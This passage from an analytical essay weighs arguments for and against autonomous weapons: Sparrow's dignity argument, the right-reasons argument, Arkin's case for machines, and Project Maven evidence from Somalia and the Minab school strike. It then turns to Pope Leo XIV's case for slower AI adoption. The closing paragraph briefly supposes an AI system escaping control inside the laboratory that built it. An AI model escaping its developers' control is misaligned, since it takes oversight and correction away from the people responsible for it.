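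Sparrow therefore bases his later argument on what people understand a weapon to express. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. The duty to respect the dead does not depend on convention, although what counts as mutilation partly does. Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill people, and infers that most people already regard such killing as treating human beings like vermin. He thinks this is enough to justify trying to establish a ban.

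Simpson and Müller expect this revulsion to fade as robots become familiar. They compare it with people's early reluctance to use self-checkout machines in supermarkets, and note that few people now think artillery disrespectful. The checkout comparison is weak because checkouts don't kill people, but the artillery comparison is good. If they are right, the moral status of autonomous weapons depends partly on what states do next, because a ban would reinforce the feeling that such killing is degrading, while years of routine use would erode it. Sparrow's argument is therefore a reason to act early, but it cannot show that people who no longer felt the revulsion would be mistaken.

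In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) asks why a machine's decision over life and death should violate anyone's dignity, and argues that the problem is something without consciousness attacking someone who has it. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, the Jesuit in training who wrote the 2026 ICRC essay against letting machines choose who dies, objects that when a machine kills, no person "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" at the moment it happens.

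Taken literally, Owuamanam's requirement would also condemn the missile officer, who may no longer be paying attention when her missile lands. If he allows her to make the choice before launch, he needs to say how long before and how much she must know. He also compares autonomous weapons with poison, which he argues states banned because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. That comparison fits a munition over a busy road much better than one over an empty desert.

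### Killing for the right reasons

Christian writers on just war have long cared about a soldier's motives. Augustine thought a soldier should fight for peace and not out of cruelty. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who had earlier defended the duty to use drones, drew on this tradition in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons.

John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out other writers' argument that a programmed machine cannot make moral judgements. They argue that it could do so only if someone could write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules, and that nobody can, because following any set of rules would sometimes be wrong. Danaher replies that a machine could learn from examples and infer principles that nobody had written down. His reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because today's leading AI systems learn in this way.

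Danaher also describes a case in which a machine's lack of moral judgement might not matter. A slow but conscientious soldier picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a fast machine with no moral understanding does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell the people whom the soldier would wrongly kill that his moral judgement makes up for his higher error rate.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore add an argument that is meant to hold even if the machine always picks the right target:

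1. Whoever selects and kills a person in war must do so for the right reasons, for example because that person threatens others.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. A machine has none of these.
4. So it is wrong to let a machine select and kill people, even if it chooses exactly as a good soldier would.

Armies do not examine soldiers' motives in this way. A rifleman who hates the enemy but shoots only lawful targets commits no crime, and his commander will probably never learn what he felt. The three philosophers answer that most people would still object to a government that had a policy of filling its army with sociopaths, however well they obeyed the rules. But people might object mainly because they doubt that sociopaths would go on obeying. If the government could guarantee their obedience, the objection would be much weaker.

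Purves and Jenkins have since qualified the argument. With Skerker, they note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, this would favour replacing them with machines. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, Young (2022) also considers whether the weapon's behaviour expresses its commander's reasons, and finds that this gives no reason to prefer human troops. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, James Simpson (2024) considers the argument unsound. Even its original proponents allowed that a machine's much lower rate of mistakes could outweigh it.

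Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer a different argument, based on an implicit contract between soldiers. They argue that a soldier who enlists gives up his right not to be attacked, but only with respect to enemies who can bear duties in return and who understand the value of a life. Those enemies cannot pass their permission to attack him on to a machine. The philosophers compare them to an accountant, who may not send a client's tax papers to another firm just because she let him see them.

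Conscripts are a problem for this argument because they never agreed to anything, and the philosophers defer explaining why they are bound. The contract's terms can also be disputed, since nobody wrote them down. A defender of autonomous weapons could say that soldiers accept the risk of any lawful weapon. Skerker and his colleagues reply that a soldier who fires a gun does the targeting himself, whereas an autonomous weapon does its own. The officer's munition may or may not do its own targeting, depending on how she set it.

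### When the officer has still decided

MacIntosh (2017) argues that sending a robot into battle is morally much like sending a soldier, because in both cases a commander delegates the task to an agent she does not then directly control. A commander who sends a soldier to destroy enemy vehicles does not choose each vehicle either. But the soldier does, and he can hold his fire if he sees a child in the back. When she sends a robot, her judgement is the only human one, so it has to cover every killing.

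It can do so without her knowing who will die. The ICRC's legal requirement, that she satisfy herself at launch that every possible strike would be lawful, can also serve as a moral test, one that distinguishes between settings that look alike on her screen. If she has good reason to be satisfied, she has decided to destroy those vehicles, and the munition merely finds one. But if a strike could be justified only by facts she could not know at launch, she has left part of the decision to the machine.

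| Area (10 square kilometres in each case) | Time | Target type | Has the officer decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert where scouts have just counted twelve enemy tanks and seen nobody else | 10 minutes | That model of tank | Yes |
| The same desert | Two hours | That model of tank | Probably, if she can watch for surrender and call off the attack |
| Farmland crossed by a main road | 10 minutes | Pick-up trucks with mounted guns | Only if she knows whose trucks they are and who is near them |
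| The same farmland | Two hours | Any large truck | No |
| A town | Any | People carrying long objects | No |

Time can matter more than area. A square of 10 square kilometres is a little over three kilometres wide, so a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in just over three minutes. In two hours, the traffic on its main road could change completely more than thirty times. The officer might have studied every vehicle there at launch and still know nothing about the one the munition strikes. This problem seldom arises with a shell, which lands within a minute or two, but it is extreme with a mine, which can wait for decades.

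How much a weapon's sensors can establish depends on the type of target. A tank's shape is good evidence that it is a military object, but a long object in someone's hands might be a rifle or a spade. Even with a tank, the shape does not show whether the crew has surrendered. Sparrow thinks that confining a weapon to a "kill box", a carefully marked area, would greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks, but that recognising enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight would still be very difficult.

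*A case for “killer robots”* quotes a passage from Burri that contains a similar restriction. He argues that the machine need not deliberate about morality if a conscientious officer deploys it only where it can recognise targets that she may permissibly attack. This argument is right for the first setting in the table. It is less reassuring when the munition searches a main road for two hours, because the officer's knowledge of the place goes out of date during the search.

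The political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguishes autonomous munitions from autonomous platforms and from systems that run whole operations. The officer who deploys the weapon decides less in each successive category. Simpson and Müller think it feasible that robots patrolling a border and attacking armoured vehicles would put civilians at less risk than soldiers would. They may be right, but if such a robot patrols for a month, no officer has judged the particular tank it destroys on the 23rd day. A weapon can therefore be safe enough by their standard and still kill people whom nobody decided to kill.

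Requiring the officer to approve each strike would not always solve this, since approval can be nominal. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who see other aircraft as icons that a computer has already labelled friend or foe. A pilot who shoots because of the label has approved a killing without exercising judgment about it. The officer in the desert case did exercise that judgment, even without approving each strike.

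Asaro's phrase "in each and every case" can therefore be read strictly or loosely. If it requires a human to approve each strike at the moment it happens, it rules out every setting in the table. If it requires only a human judgement that covers each strike, it allows the first setting and perhaps the second. The looser reading is easier to defend, because the stricter one would also rule out many cruise missiles.

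### If a machine judged as well as a person

"Judging as well as a person" could simply mean that the machine reaches the same verdicts as a careful officer. Such a machine would tell a spade from a rifle and recognise a surrender, but it might understand nothing. Its existence would disprove the claim that no program can match human moral judgement in practice. People who oppose autonomous weapons because a heat signature is too crude a basis for killing would also lose that objection.

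The responsibility argument would weaken but not disappear. The machine would sometimes kill the wrong people, as careful officers do, but a court could not try the machine. Skerker and his colleagues mention an earlier argument by two of them that if a machine never made mistakes, it would be mysterious why having no one to blame for mistakes should matter. That argument applies only to a flawless machine. If the machine were only as good as a person, states would still need to decide in advance who must investigate its mistakes, answer for them and pay compensation.

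The right-reasons argument and the soldiers' contract would still apply to such a machine, because their proponents designed them to, but they would also still face the objections about soldiers' motives and the contract's terms. The dignity argument would still apply in the form that requires a human being to judge each killing. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this form to campaigners because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than complaints about accuracy are. But no test of the machine could show that the argument is correct, and someone who thinks that only the outcome matters will see no reason to keep a human in the decision.

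Improving an autonomous weapon's judgement would not change who decides to kill. If an officer let the improved weapon choose targets across a whole town for a week, it might choose very well, but she would not have decided on any of them. If she sent it over a desert for only ten minutes, she would already have made the decision herself and would hardly need its judgement. Better judgement therefore makes uses in which no human decides safer and more tempting, but no more acceptable to people who believe that a human must decide.

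The phrase could also mean that the machine was a full moral agent, one that understood what a life is worth, could refuse an order and could suffer if it did wrong. Sparrow doubts that such a machine will ever exist but admits that it could be responsible for its actions. It could also act for the right reasons, and soldiers might have grounds to include it in their contract. The only remaining objection would be that the decision belongs to human beings in particular. A Catholic can defend that by appealing to the image of God, but a secular philosopher would have to explain why being human matters more than having a conscience. Sparrow also points out that an army would have to be as concerned about the destruction of such machines as about the deaths of its soldiers, so sending the machines into battle in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone.

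## Whether autonomous weapons spare civilians or make war easier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do because they would feel neither fear nor anger, though he does not expect a machine to have a conscience. The Holy See predicts that these weapons will make governments more willing to fight. Both could be right, since each strike might kill fewer civilians while armies carried out many more strikes.

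### Arkin's comparison with frightened soldiers

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why machines might one day obey the law of war better than people. The first is that a robot could hold its fire when a threat is uncertain, because the army would lose only a machine. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and does not stop, for example, the driver may be a bomber or a father taking his daughter to hospital, and a soldier who waits to find out may die.

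Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster and to be unaffected by stress. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and he cites this as a likely factor in the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also report crimes by the soldiers beside them, who might then commit fewer.

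Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. A person steering the robot from a safe base could also wait for the car to stop. Autonomy adds most when events move too fast for an operator to respond or when jamming cuts the operator's link to the robot.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported that they had hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat non-combatants.

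These figures show that human conduct in war could be much better. However, they are self-reported, and they measure attitudes and mistreatment rather than unlawful killings. The survey also did not test any machines. A loitering munition cannot commit some kinds of mistreatment, such as kicking a prisoner, but it can still harm civilians by destroying the wrong house.

Another of Arkin's sources could support his opponents. In a US Army study of 400 men in the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since challenged the figure. If many soldiers do hesitate to kill, replacing them with machines removes that restraint as well as a source of crimes.

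Arkin was convinced that machines could outperform soldiers ethically, but he said it was too early to tell whether his own project would succeed. Engineers still had to turn the law into rules that a machine could apply in real time, and to build sensors that could tell combatants from non-combatants. Arkin (2014) again left open how well such systems could obey humanitarian law. He does not campaign for the weapons and has written that he hopes nobody will ever need them, but he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Sparrow objects that doing better than soldiers would justify the weapons only if consequences were all that mattered.

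### Target-finding software in Somalia and Syria

Most of the battlefield evidence is about software that only recommends targets, so it cannot show how a weapon would behave on its own. Arkin hopes, in part, that machine vision will make targeting more careful, and the evidence can show whether it has.

The Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone video and other surveillance. It reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what followed, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

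| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

If the death rate had stayed at 39 per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and the other 19 to the higher rate per strike.

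This does not prove that Maven caused any of them. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it let less senior officers approve strikes. Looser rules alone could have produced the whole increase, and more civilians might even have died without Maven. Still, the figures make it hard to cite Somalia as a success for AI targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

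Early versions of Maven detected objects in new terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, which Bot Mutiny cites by way of Shabibi's article. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the software on drone footage from there. They are also weak evidence about the much better systems of 2026.

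Shabibi also describes one case from Syria in 2019. While American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm and both friends died. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

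If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but nobody established who was in it. Better detection helps civilians only if someone checks what the system has found, and without that check it gives an army more targets to attack.

### Deference to software in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, it would have marked as many as 3,700 people by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking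 intelligence.

The best-documented case is the American missile strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The United States first denied striking the area, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found it responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

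The error began with a record that people had failed to update. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

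AI made the error easier to miss. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, and Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site.

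No evidence has emerged that AI chose the school by itself, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also reports the head of Central Command's assurance that humans kept the final decision. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the strike, but the Holy See's rule that people need time to question a recommendation might have.

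Palantir, which supplies the Maven system, denies responsibility for the underlying data and maintains that nothing shows its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the company later built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some. This partly supports Arkin, because software that compared recent images with the database might have saved the children. But the staff relied on their existing system for a check it did not perform.

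Laboratory studies have found similar deference. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. These participants missed problems that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored the flight better.

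In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help officers, but a short course could make them more credulous. Most participants, however, were members of the public, and none had to decide whether to kill anyone.

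An officer is sometimes right to defer to a program. If it errs in 5 per cent of cases and she errs in 10 per cent, she will do better by following it than by overruling it at random. Her review improves the results only if she can spot the program's errors, which takes time and independent information. An officer at Central Command who had looked at a recent picture of the school would have had both.

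### Weapons that attack on their own

There is much less evidence about weapons that pick their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had found and attacked targets without an operator, though only on a small scale. More commonly, Ukrainian drones use software to finish an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. The developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) considered Minab an example of a danger already familiar from such semi-autonomous warfare. This is a practitioner's judgement, and no public count compares the wrongful deaths caused by autonomous drones in Ukraine with those caused by piloted ones.

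The record of older weapons also does not show whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians. We cannot predict what an autonomous drone would do in a town from the record of ships' automatic guns at sea. Because mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, their record does not test Arkin's argument, which is about machines that can make that distinction.

### Whether drones make leaders readier to use force

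In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether the absence of a crew could explain such differences in response.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional crisis in which an enemy had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. He told four teams that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four airmen had died. He kept everything else the same.

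All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team whose airmen had died said "the gloves are off". If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of random assignment putting all three in the crewed group was 1 in 35.

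Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. They again favoured milder action after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so the difference does not depend only on deaths.

These results cover what happens after a clash begins. The evidence on whether clashes begin more often favours the Holy See. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he concludes that drones are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". Drones also attract more attacks. In one of his surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an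 equally threatening jet with a pilot, according to the reviewer Alnajar.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) expects conflict to become more frequent but less likely to grow into a major war. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether the two effects together mean more violence or less. That depends on the size of each effect. In a hypothetical case, two rivals have 10 clashes in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, so they can expect one war. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance to 2 per cent, they can expect 0.6 wars. If the chance falls only to 4 per cent, they can expect 1.2.

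The war games have limits. All the players had American military experience, and elected leaders might care more about public anger. The lost aircraft carried no weapons, so the games cannot show how a country responds when a drone kills its citizens. The players also discussed their response for half an hour, and several talked their teammates out of a harsher one.

Above all, people remotely controlled the drones in these studies. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so autonomy may not make leaders much bolder for that reason. But autonomy does let one operator launch many more weapons, and it lets those weapons respond before people have discussed what to do. In a war game that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that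 the restraint Lin-Greenberg found may depend on people having time to exercise it.

If leaders are more tempted to go to war when their weapons carry no crew, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of that temptation in place, because governments could still use remotely piloted drones. The Holy See's prediction therefore supports limits on all uncrewed weapons at least as strongly as it supports a ban on autonomous ones.

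### When fewer mistakes still mean more deaths

In an invented example, an army's soldiers carry out 100 strikes a year and wrongly kill 10 people. Machines would wrongly kill only 5 people per 100 strikes, so Arkin is right about them. But because machines are cheap and put no soldier at risk, the army triples its strikes to 300, and wrongful deaths rise from 10 to 15.

The break-even increase in strikes is the human rate of wrongful deaths per strike divided by the machine rate. If humans cause 10 wrongful deaths per 100 strikes and machines cause 5, machines save innocent lives as long as the army less than doubles its strikes. If machines caused only one, the army could carry out almost ten times as many strikes and still cause fewer wrongful deaths than humans would have.

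In Somalia, the number of American strikes grew about 2.4 times, and civilian deaths per 100 strikes rose from 39 to 52. American forces would have had to cut that rate to about 16 to keep total civilian deaths from rising.

Extra strikes can also save people. In the invented example, the 200 additional strikes might destroy artillery that was shelling a town. If they prevented more than five civilian deaths, fewer civilians would die overall. Much depends on whether the army uses its cheaper weapons against more artillery like this or against targets it would previously have thought too minor to attack.

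A more precise weapon can make each strike safer for civilians but also lead a law-abiding army to carry out more strikes. If the weapon halves the expected civilian harm, some strikes that would have been disproportionate become lawful, and a conscientious commander may order them.

### The records that would settle the dispute

| Question | Records that would answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
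| Do autonomous weapons make fewer wrongful attacks than people? | What selected each target, what the sensors showed and who died, for comparable strikes by both | Armed forces, with test results at manufacturers |
| Does AI advice improve an officer's choices? | Each recommendation, the time she spent on it, and whether she rejected it | Armed forces and software suppliers |
| Do uncrewed weapons lower the threshold for force? | The options leaders considered, and whether they would have sent crews if they had no drones | Governments |

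Researchers would also need to know about attacks that crews called off, because strike counts alone leave out the times when a person's hesitation saved someone. For Maven, they could compare units that received the software at different times but fought under the same rules. That would separate the software's effect from that of looser rules, which isn't possible with the Somali figures.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the number that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's total for 2025, which leaves out airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. That total cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the death rate.

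Armies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew how a weapon recognised tanks could disguise his own or make buses look like them. But this hardly explains withholding the number of strikes that used AI, or the findings about a school whose location everyone knows. Such disclosures can embarrass a government and expose it to legal claims. In October 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold back the Minab report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. The House and the Senate had each drafted provisions to compel the report's release.

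Some of the data needed to judge whether autonomous weapons spare civilians may never exist. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Without such maps, investigators have less to compare with the assessment a weapon or its operator made at the time.

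The threshold for using force is harder still to study, even with full access to records. Minutes can show that a president chose a drone strike, but they seldom show what he would have done without drones. One exception is Donald Trump, who explained why he had held back after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying, "We had nobody in the drone." Trump added that a crew's death would have made "a big, big difference".

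## The religious case for slowing AI

Staff at US Central Command depended on Maven, and Pope Leo XIV worries that outside war, too, people come to depend on AI before laws and institutions can keep it in check. But he asks for less of a slowdown than many headlines suggest. The clearest call with religious backing to slow the most advanced AI is in a declaration that Nobel laureates and others signed in Rome in July 2026.

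### What Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's most direct statement about speed is in paragraph 106 of the encyclical, where he defends prudence, rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" (quoted in NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed to Protect*, 2026). He denies that such caution amounts to opposition. The word "adopting" limits the request to the people and institutions that use AI, and "at times" limits it to some cases. A hospital, for example, might be right to adopt one system quickly and wait for another.

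A network of 300 Catholic schools considering an AI reading tutor could try it in ten schools for a year. If the children there read worse, the network will have spared pupils at the other 290 schools. If they read better, those pupils will have missed a year of better teaching. The case for waiting is strongest when a trial could detect a mistake that would be serious or hard to reverse. The Catholic Church runs well over 100,000 schools and thousands of hospitals, so slower adoption there would affect many people.

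In paragraph 107, Leo says that politics must be able to slow things down. A city engineer needs the authority to close a bridge even if she hopes it will stay open. To have similar authority over frontier AI, officials would need to know which models companies are training, employ people who can judge the risks, and have a law that lets them order a delay. Depending on the law, they might delay the use of AI, its release, or the training of new models.

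In paragraph 110, Leo asks for AI to be free of armed, commercial and geopolitical competition. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he said that AI must be "disarmed", by which he meant much more than removing it from weapons. He wanted it "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026).

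Less competition could slow AI without anyone ordering a slowdown. Two companies might each want to test a new model for six months but release it after one because they fear losing customers to the other. If an agreement removed that fear, both could take the full six months. But if competition ended because one company won, that company could still release models as quickly as it liked, and it would add to the power that Leo thinks is already concentrated in too few companies. His request therefore makes sense only if rivals cooperate under common rules.

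| What might slow down | What the three paragraphs support |
|---|---|
| Adoption | A slower pace at times (106) |
| Public release | No direct request, but governments could order delays (107) and companies would have less reason to hurry (110) |
| Growth in frontier capability | The same indirect support |
| Building superintelligence | No specific request, though a government could use the power in 107 to stop it |

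### Headlines about a pause

NTD's headline says that a slower pace of "developing" AI might be needed, but the sentence it quotes says "adopting". Schools and hospitals could follow Leo's advice to adopt AI more slowly while laboratories continued to develop it at full speed. The Associated Press (AP) report *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* describes the encyclical as calling for a slowdown of the technology. That is fair if it includes slower use, but many readers will take it to mean slower development. A later AP report, *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, does not mention a slowdown and summarises the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit.

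*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), in the Jesuit magazine *America*, presents Pope Leo as having talked about a pause long before the public alarm of September 2026. None of the three paragraphs contains a request for laboratories to stop work. The pause the Holy See has clearly requested is the moratorium on autonomous weapons.

In paragraph 106 of the encyclical, Leo asks people to slow down sometimes, though some readers miss this. *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026), a commentary from the International Center for Law and Religion Studies at Brigham Young University, describes his aim as "not to slow social change but to accompany" it. This may describe his general purpose well, but it does not fit his request in paragraph 106.

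### Why the pace matters to Leo

One of Leo's reasons is that norms and institutions lag behind the technology. If a parliament takes three years to pass a law on AI and companies release new models every six months, six generations of models will appear before the law passes. By then, schools and offices may depend on the models so heavily that removing them would be expensive.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a new technology while they do not yet know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it is hard to change. Slower adoption gives them more time to act while change is still easy, but it helps only if somebody uses that time to write rules or run trials. People also discover some harms only by using a technology, so a complete stop would leave them knowing little more than before.

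Leo also objects that a few companies decide for everyone. Slower development alone would not change this, because a company that took twice as long to build a model would still decide alone what to build. His objection supports the public power in paragraph 107 more than it supports a slower pace. But a government that regulates AI companies may also buy their targeting software, which gives it an interest in faster development.

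He gave another reason at a Vatican meeting on 30 October 2026, according to Europa Press. He said that people who see AI only as a race to win risk watching the finish line and forgetting those left behind. For example, a firm racing to automate its call centre has more reason to count the months it saves than the clerks in their fifties who never find another job.

Slowing AI can also leave people behind. If AI could find a treatment two years sooner, patients who could not wait would die because of a delay. The words "at times" in paragraph 106 allow Leo to support fast adoption of a tested medical tool and slow adoption of a program that screens job applicants.

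None of these reasons requires belief in God. They also bind Catholics less than Leo's teaching on machines and killing does. Whether a school should wait a year depends on facts and forecasts, and Leo says in the encyclical that the Church does not claim a definitive opinion on very specific questions and welcomes serious debate among experts. A Catholic programmer who shares his concern for those left behind might therefore conclude that faster AI would help those people most.

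### Babel and Jerusalem

In the introduction to his encyclical, Leo illustrates the choice facing humanity with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, people who share one language build a city with a tower to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them, and they abandon the city, which becomes known as Babel. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem, finds its walls in ruins, and persuades priests, merchants and whole families to each rebuild a section.

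Babel represents power that serves the builders' own ambition, in contrast to Jerusalem, which represents shared work for the common good. In an old rabbinic legend, nobody paid attention when a man fell from the tower, but when a brick fell, the builders sat down and wept because it would take so long to replace.

The two stories differ in who builds and for whom. The stories offer less support for slowing down, since Nehemiah's people worked from dawn until the stars came out and finished the wall in 52 days. The builders were also armed. They feared an attack by hostile neighbours, so half of Nehemiah's men stood guard with spears while the others built.

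Nehemiah did make time for people the project might have left behind. During the work, poor families complained that they had mortgaged their fields to buy grain and that some of their children were already slaves. He called an assembly and made the lenders return the land. The story therefore supports building quickly if everyone takes part and the leaders deal with injustice as it arises, so a general case for slowing AI has to depend on Leo's other arguments.

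### What Leo said in September and October 2026

Leo spoke about Babel again on 25 September, in a speech in Paris to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. This time he contrasted it with Pentecost, when, according to the Acts of the Apostles, visitors from many nations each heard the apostles speak in their own language. Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* reports that he used Babel to represent globalisation without fraternity and Pentecost to represent dialogue between nations.

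The pope also called it a paradox that people attribute intelligence to computers while discarding human beings they no longer consider productive. He warned that people are casting dignity aside in the name of efficiency (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity 'discarded'*). The builders in the rabbinic legend made the same mistake when they mourned the brick and not the worker.

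In a speech at the Élysée Palace, the French president's residence, Leo said that people urgently needed an education in ethics to avoid losing their humanity in a "paradise of machines", according to Sözcü's *Papa'dan yapay zeka çağrısı*. His Paris speeches were mainly about what people value. At UNESCO he complained that communication had become much faster but not necessarily truer, though neither Veja nor Sözcü reports any request to slow AI.

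Pope Leo spoke more directly about danger on the flight home on 28 September, when a journalist asked what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people should take them seriously. He also criticised technology executives who want no guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

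Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to meet and look at what was already happening and what might come. OK! Magazine's *Pope Leo Says AI Fears Aren't 'Fake News'* (2026) describes him as "relatively optimistic" that people could develop safeguards if they stopped arguing over power and "who gets there first".

Leo's answer on the plane goes beyond paragraph 106 in one respect. Slower adoption by schools and hospitals does little to protect against an AI system that escapes control inside the laboratory that built it, so someone who takes that danger seriously has a reason to slow the growth of capability itself. Leo did not draw this conclusion and asked only for talks.

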